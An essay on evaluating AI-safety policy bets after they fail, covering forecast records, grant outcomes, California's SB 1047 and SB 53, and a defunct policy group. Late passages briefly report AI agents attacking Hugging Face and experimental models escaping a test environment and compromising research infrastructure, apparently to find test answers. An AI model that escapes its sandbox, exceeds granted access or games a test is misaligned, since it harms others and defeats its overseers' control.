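Even if the controls sharpened the contest over chips, Chinese companies did not necessarily take more risks with AI, because a company with fewer chips may want to race harder but be able to do less. The controls also did not end all cooperation on safety. China signed the Bletchley declaration 13 months after the rule, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both steps were modest, and there might have been larger ones without the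 controls. The controls probably sharpened the contest over chips, with a likelihood of about 70%. The chance that they made AI development more dangerous on balance is closer to even, and no evidence so far justifies a very different estimate.

The answer depends mostly on what Americans do with the lead. Buchanan says the controls give the country time, and it gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He was thinking of how quickly the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI. For someone worried about extreme risks, the time is useful only if the leading companies use some of it for safety, which is easier when their nearest foreign rivals are a year behind rather than a month.

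## Telling a good bet that failed from a bad bet

A single failure is weak evidence that a bet was bad, so a fair judgment depends mostly on what the people who made the bet knew, wrote and did before they learned the result.

Suppose a group campaigns for a state law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The legislature passes the bill, but the governor vetoes it. The table lists five kinds of evidence about whether the campaign was worth trying.

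| Evidence | The bet looks better if | The bet looks worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Odds written down beforehand | The group gave the bill a 20% chance, and about a fifth of its past 20% forecasts came true | The group told its funder the bill was almost certain to pass |
| Base rate for similar efforts | One in five similar bills had become law | Ten similar bills had died, and nobody in the group had checked |
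| The link that broke | The governor had promised to sign, then changed her mind | The governor had vetoed the same bill a year earlier |
| Alternatives rejected | Old notes compare the bill with a voluntary scheme and explain the choice | The group never considered anything else |
| Response to warnings | Told that small firms would object, the group exempted them | The group ignored the warning, and small firms led the opposition |

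No row is conclusive, because even a careful group can overlook an option, and a group can write down a number without being careful. Dated records are the most useful evidence, because after a defeat anybody can offer the defences that Tetlock heard from experts, such as that they were almost right.

### Forecasts with a date on them

Staff at Open Philanthropy often make predictions when they recommend a grant. They give the probability that something will happen by a deadline, and later mark the prediction true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews the results across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 382 as true and 361 as false.

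The forecasts matched the results reasonably well at most levels of confidence. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true slightly more than half the time, though this group contained only eight scored predictions.

Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and its result:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here *pᵢ* is the forecast probability, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, about the same as untrained first-year participants in a well-known forecasting tournament. They judged their own uncertainty well but were less good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Prieto's colleague Muehlhauser suspected this was due to a lack of effort, since staff made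 most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

Such a record helps when a grant fails and its investigator says she had always given it a 30% chance of success. A colleague can look up what she wrote and how often her other 30% forecasts came true. But the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could score an ambiguous result in their own favor. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and they may differ from the scored ones.

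The published examples also mostly concern early steps in a theory of impact. Staff predicted whether a grantee would hire analysts, have staff in two more European countries or deserve another grant. Someone could forecast all of these well without knowing whether a policy would make AI safer.

### How similar bets turned out

Most of the Washington lobbying disputes in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues led to no change, which gives a base rate for lobbying there. The closest thing to a base rate for small, speculative grants is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on extreme risks, including AI. Sempere searched online for the outcomes of 23 of its grants at least two years after the fund made them.

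| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40%. He found this disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a funder that accepts many failures in exchange for a few large successes. A funder with poor judgement could also succeed a third of the time, so judging the funder also requires knowing how large the successes were.

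The success rate is also uncertain because six of the 23 grants had little information available. Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48%. If those six did well too, the figure is 74%. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

The "expected" in these ratings is also a weak point, because Sempere found the fund's reasons for some grants opaque and had to supply part of the expectation himself afterward. He rated a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI as more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He could not say whether the videos had produced researchers or changed society. If the fund had written down a target for either, a reviewer would have known what to look for.

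He found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better than those who had not. Funders could use this to make the odds they write down more accurate.

### What people knew about policy goals

A campaign can win its policy and still fail if the policy does not reduce the risk. People in the field knew that the link between policy and reduced risk was weak. Muehlhauser reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with other experienced people, and that they had reached "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely.

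Anyone who confidently backed a particular policy in 2021 and later found that it did harm therefore cannot claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Muehlhauser advised people to gain skills and credibility they could use once the goals were clearer. Following that advice was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, whatever those people went on to achieve.

Max Räuker and Michael Aird measured opinion more systematically in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022 they wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Respondents judged whether each of 53 policy goals should be funded, and described their overall plan for managing advanced AI.

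Aird later regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT, since readers would find odd omissions in it. The timing helps in judging old bets, however, because hindsight about ChatGPT cannot have influenced the answers. If a funder now says that there was no serious alternative to a grant made in 2022, a critic can check that claim against the other goals on the list. The results would have been even more useful if they had been public from the start, but readers had to request access until July 2023, when Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link.

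By April 2023 Muehlhauser favoured twelve policies, including licences for the most advanced models, reports of AI incidents and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. In a footnote he listed five kinds of policy he had deliberately left out. He omitted a national computing service for researchers, for example, because it would speed up AI and let more people train dangerous models. Few documents from the period record rejected options so clearly.

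He did not estimate how likely the United States was to adopt any of the twelve. A reader, Andre Ferretti, opened a prediction market on each, with a deadline of 2028. After that, anyone can compare the earlier odds with what happened.

### Ten failures and one election

With enough bets, results begin to reveal judgement. Suppose, as before, that good bets succeed 20% of the time and bad ones 5%, and that an outsider thinks a funder's strategy is equally likely to produce either kind. If ten independent bets all fail, then

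P(good strategy | ten failures) = 0.80¹⁰ / (0.80¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) = 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.599) ≈ 0.15

One success among the ten would leave the figure at 46%, and two would raise it to 80%. An evaluator therefore needs the complete list of bets, because omitting or adding one success changes the verdict.

Policy bets are rarely independent. Suppose all ten bets depend on an election with even odds. If the unsympathetic party wins, all ten fail. If it loses, good bets succeed 40% of the time and bad ones 10%. Each bet has the same overall chance of success as before, but the failures now tend to happen together.

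| Failures, with no successes | Chance the strategy was good, if the bets were independent | The same chance, if all depended on one election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 15% | 43% |
| 20 | 3% | 47% |

In the last column, ten failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Twenty are weaker evidence than five, because the more bets fail together, the more likely it is that the election caused all the failures. If the outsider already knows that the unsympathetic party won, the failures are no evidence about the individual bets, and the chance stays at 50%.

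The outsider can still criticise the funder for staking everything on one election, because the funder could have backed some work in other countries or with the other party.

Biden's executive order and the original mission of the American AI Safety Institute both depended heavily on the outcome of the 2024 election. A critic who counts them as two failures is largely counting one event twice. The veto of California's SB 1047 came five weeks before that election, so it is separate evidence.

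### Whether SB 1047 helped SB 53

According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

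The link between SB 1047 and SB 53 is documented. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of AI experts what to do instead. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 using that group's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Without SB 1047, the group probably would not have existed.

But SB 1047 may also have made the next bill harder to pass. In December 2024 Leicht warned in Tech Policy Press that SB 1047's opponents would be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and which arguments worked. They did weaken SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill's supporters traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Yet SB 53 passed, which Leicht's account had made sound unlikely.

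Without SB 1047, California would have had perhaps a 30% chance of passing a law like SB 53 by the end of 2025, since New York was working on one too. SB 1047 therefore probably helped SB 53 pass.

Whether it was a good bet also depends on the alternative, which was to start with a narrower bill in 2024. Suppose the strong law was worth 10 units and the narrow one 3. Starting narrow had an 80% chance of success, so it was worth 2.4. If the strong bill failed, there was still a 60% chance of the narrow law a year later. With a chance *p* that the strong bill became law, starting strong was worth

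10p + (1 − p) × 0.6 × 3

This exceeds 2.4 when *p* is above about 7%. If the backlash would cut the chance of the later law from 60% to 20%, *p* has to be above about 19%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the chance that a narrow law leads to a stronger one. But they show that the most important forecasts from early 2024 would be the sponsors' odds of a signature and their odds of a second attempt succeeding after a defeat.

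The plan failed when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Governors sign most bills that reach them, but this one had powerful opponents. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, recalls that California's congressional delegation put pressure on Newsom after the legislature had passed the bill. Wiener could have foreseen strong opposition, and he responded to it with substantial concessions, although by Leicht's account many critics still opposed the bill. After the veto, Wiener based his next bill on advice the governor had requested.

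Events in 2026 made the stronger bill look better. According to California's complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California sued OpenAI in November under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

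The hack does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented it, because a company that can switch off its agents still has to notice what they are doing. But the hack did renew interest in the bill's proposals. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). State agencies had two months to make recommendations on kill switches, mandatory outside checks and wider incident reporting.

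SB 1047 was probably (about 70%) a good bet that failed, and it has since partly succeeded. Whether it was a good bet depends on what its backers could have expected in 2024. They could have expected that some accident might one day make people reconsider the bill, though they could not have known about the hack.

### A group that closed before its crisis

The Center for AI Policy had prepared its federal bill for such an accident. Green-Lowe thought that the AI safety community had wasted a chance in spring 2023 because it had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to support one.

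Four volunteers without political experience started the group in June 2023. It averaged about six full-time staff, held 406 meetings with congressional offices and published a model bill. The bill would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system after an inadequate audit. Three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

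In 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations and warned that the group would have to close within 30 days. It closed for lack of money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted. The attack on Hugging Face came about 13 months later.

Policy rarely changes within two years, so the failure to pass a bill is weak evidence against the bet. The alternatives are unusually well documented. Green-Lowe explained why the group did not campaign for a ban on superintelligence (staff stared blankly and ended the meeting), for voluntary standards (one company could ignore them) or for state laws (Washington could override them). State laws have since achieved more than federal ones, but his reason for rejecting them was sound, because the Senate came close to imposing a multi-year suspension of them that summer.

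In April 2025, with Republicans in control of Washington, the group also rewrote its bill to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

It did much worse on forecasts. Green-Lowe refused to tie the mission to any date and gave no odds of a crisis in a given year. He argued that even a small chance of preventing a misaligned superintelligence made the work worthwhile.

Estimating the odds would have exposed the step that failed, which was staying funded until a crisis came. If a crisis has a 25% chance of coming each year, a group with money for two years has a 44% chance of still being there when it comes. With money for five years, the chance is 76%. Green-Lowe knew that Congress might do nothing for years, yet until October 2024 he was writing all the funding applications himself, alongside two other jobs. The Center for AI Policy's last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*,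 lists a cost estimate for the model bill among the projects finished in the group's last normal week, although legislators tend to ask about cost early.

The plan therefore looks better than the bet that this group could carry it out. California's revival of SB 1047 supports the idea that officials turn to an already drafted text after a shock, but the group did not survive until then, and that was foreseeable. The crisis also does not prove that the funders who turned the group down were wrong. They had to judge in 2025 whether this team was the best use of the money, and a hack in 2026 is not evidence about that.

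Part of the bet is still undecided. The model bill is public, so if Congress passes an AI law, anyone can check whether it has the same unusual arrangement of private auditors and a small office that can overrule them.

### A plan remembered two years later

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts, reconstructs a much larger bet: the plan for surviving advanced AI as its author understood it in mid-2024. AI companies would promise to pause when tests showed danger, which would give researchers more time. Researchers would then build AI capable enough to speed up their work but not too capable to control, and use it to find technical and political solutions.

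He judged that by 2026 the companies' promises had turned out weaker than he had hoped, and the American government was hostile. But government institutes had survived, Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, and simple methods for controlling AI had kept working longer than some people expected.

This is a candid account, but weak evidence of what anyone believed in 2024. The author was recalling the plan after seeing which parts had failed, so his account may contain the memory errors that Fischhoff found. He also gave no odds. If he thought in 2024 that the companies had a 30% chance of keeping their promises, their failure to do so should hardly have surprised him, but if he thought 80%, he would need to explain why he was so confident.

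People even disagree about whose plan it was. One reader replied that it belonged more to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, than to the whole field. A memo from mid-2024 with names, odds and dates would have settled all of this quickly.

The series is much better evidence about April 2026. Its author wrote then that nobody had yet seen AI systems attempt "deliberate sabotage of lab processes". In August, according to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Whether that was sabotage is debatable, since the agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a test. Readers can debate it because he made a specific claim on a known date.

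### One page to fill in before the bet

The form below extends Open Philanthropy's prediction table to the whole bet. The sample answers are for an imaginary group that wants a state law on AI incidents. Its staff should give a dated copy to somebody outside the group before they spend anything, so that nobody can later change the recorded odds to look better.

| Entry | Sample answer |
|---|---|
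| Date, bet and cost | 10 January 2027. $400,000 over one year for a law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents |
| Each link, with odds and a deadline | A senator introduces the bill by March (70%). If so, it leaves committee by June (60%). If so, both houses pass it by September (70%). If so, the governor signs by October (70%). All four: 21% |
| Chance of the same law without this campaign | 5%, so the campaign adds 16 percentage points |
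| Value of success | $3 million, so the added chance is worth about $480,000 |
| Similar efforts | Five bills in other states, of which one became law |
| Ways it could do harm | Companies stop looking for incidents (10%). Congress reacts by overriding state laws (5%) |
| Risks shared with other bets | Two other campaigns depend on the same governor |
| Alternatives rejected, and why | A voluntary scheme, because the most careless companies would stay out. A federal bill, because it would take too long |
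| Best warning received, and the response | A former official expects small firms to lead the opposition. The draft now exempts them |
| How long the money lasts | Until December. A second attempt would need another $300,000, which nobody has promised |
| What would end the campaign early | No sponsor by 1 April |
| Who scores the forecasts, and when | A former legislative aide with no stake in the result, on 1 November 2027 |
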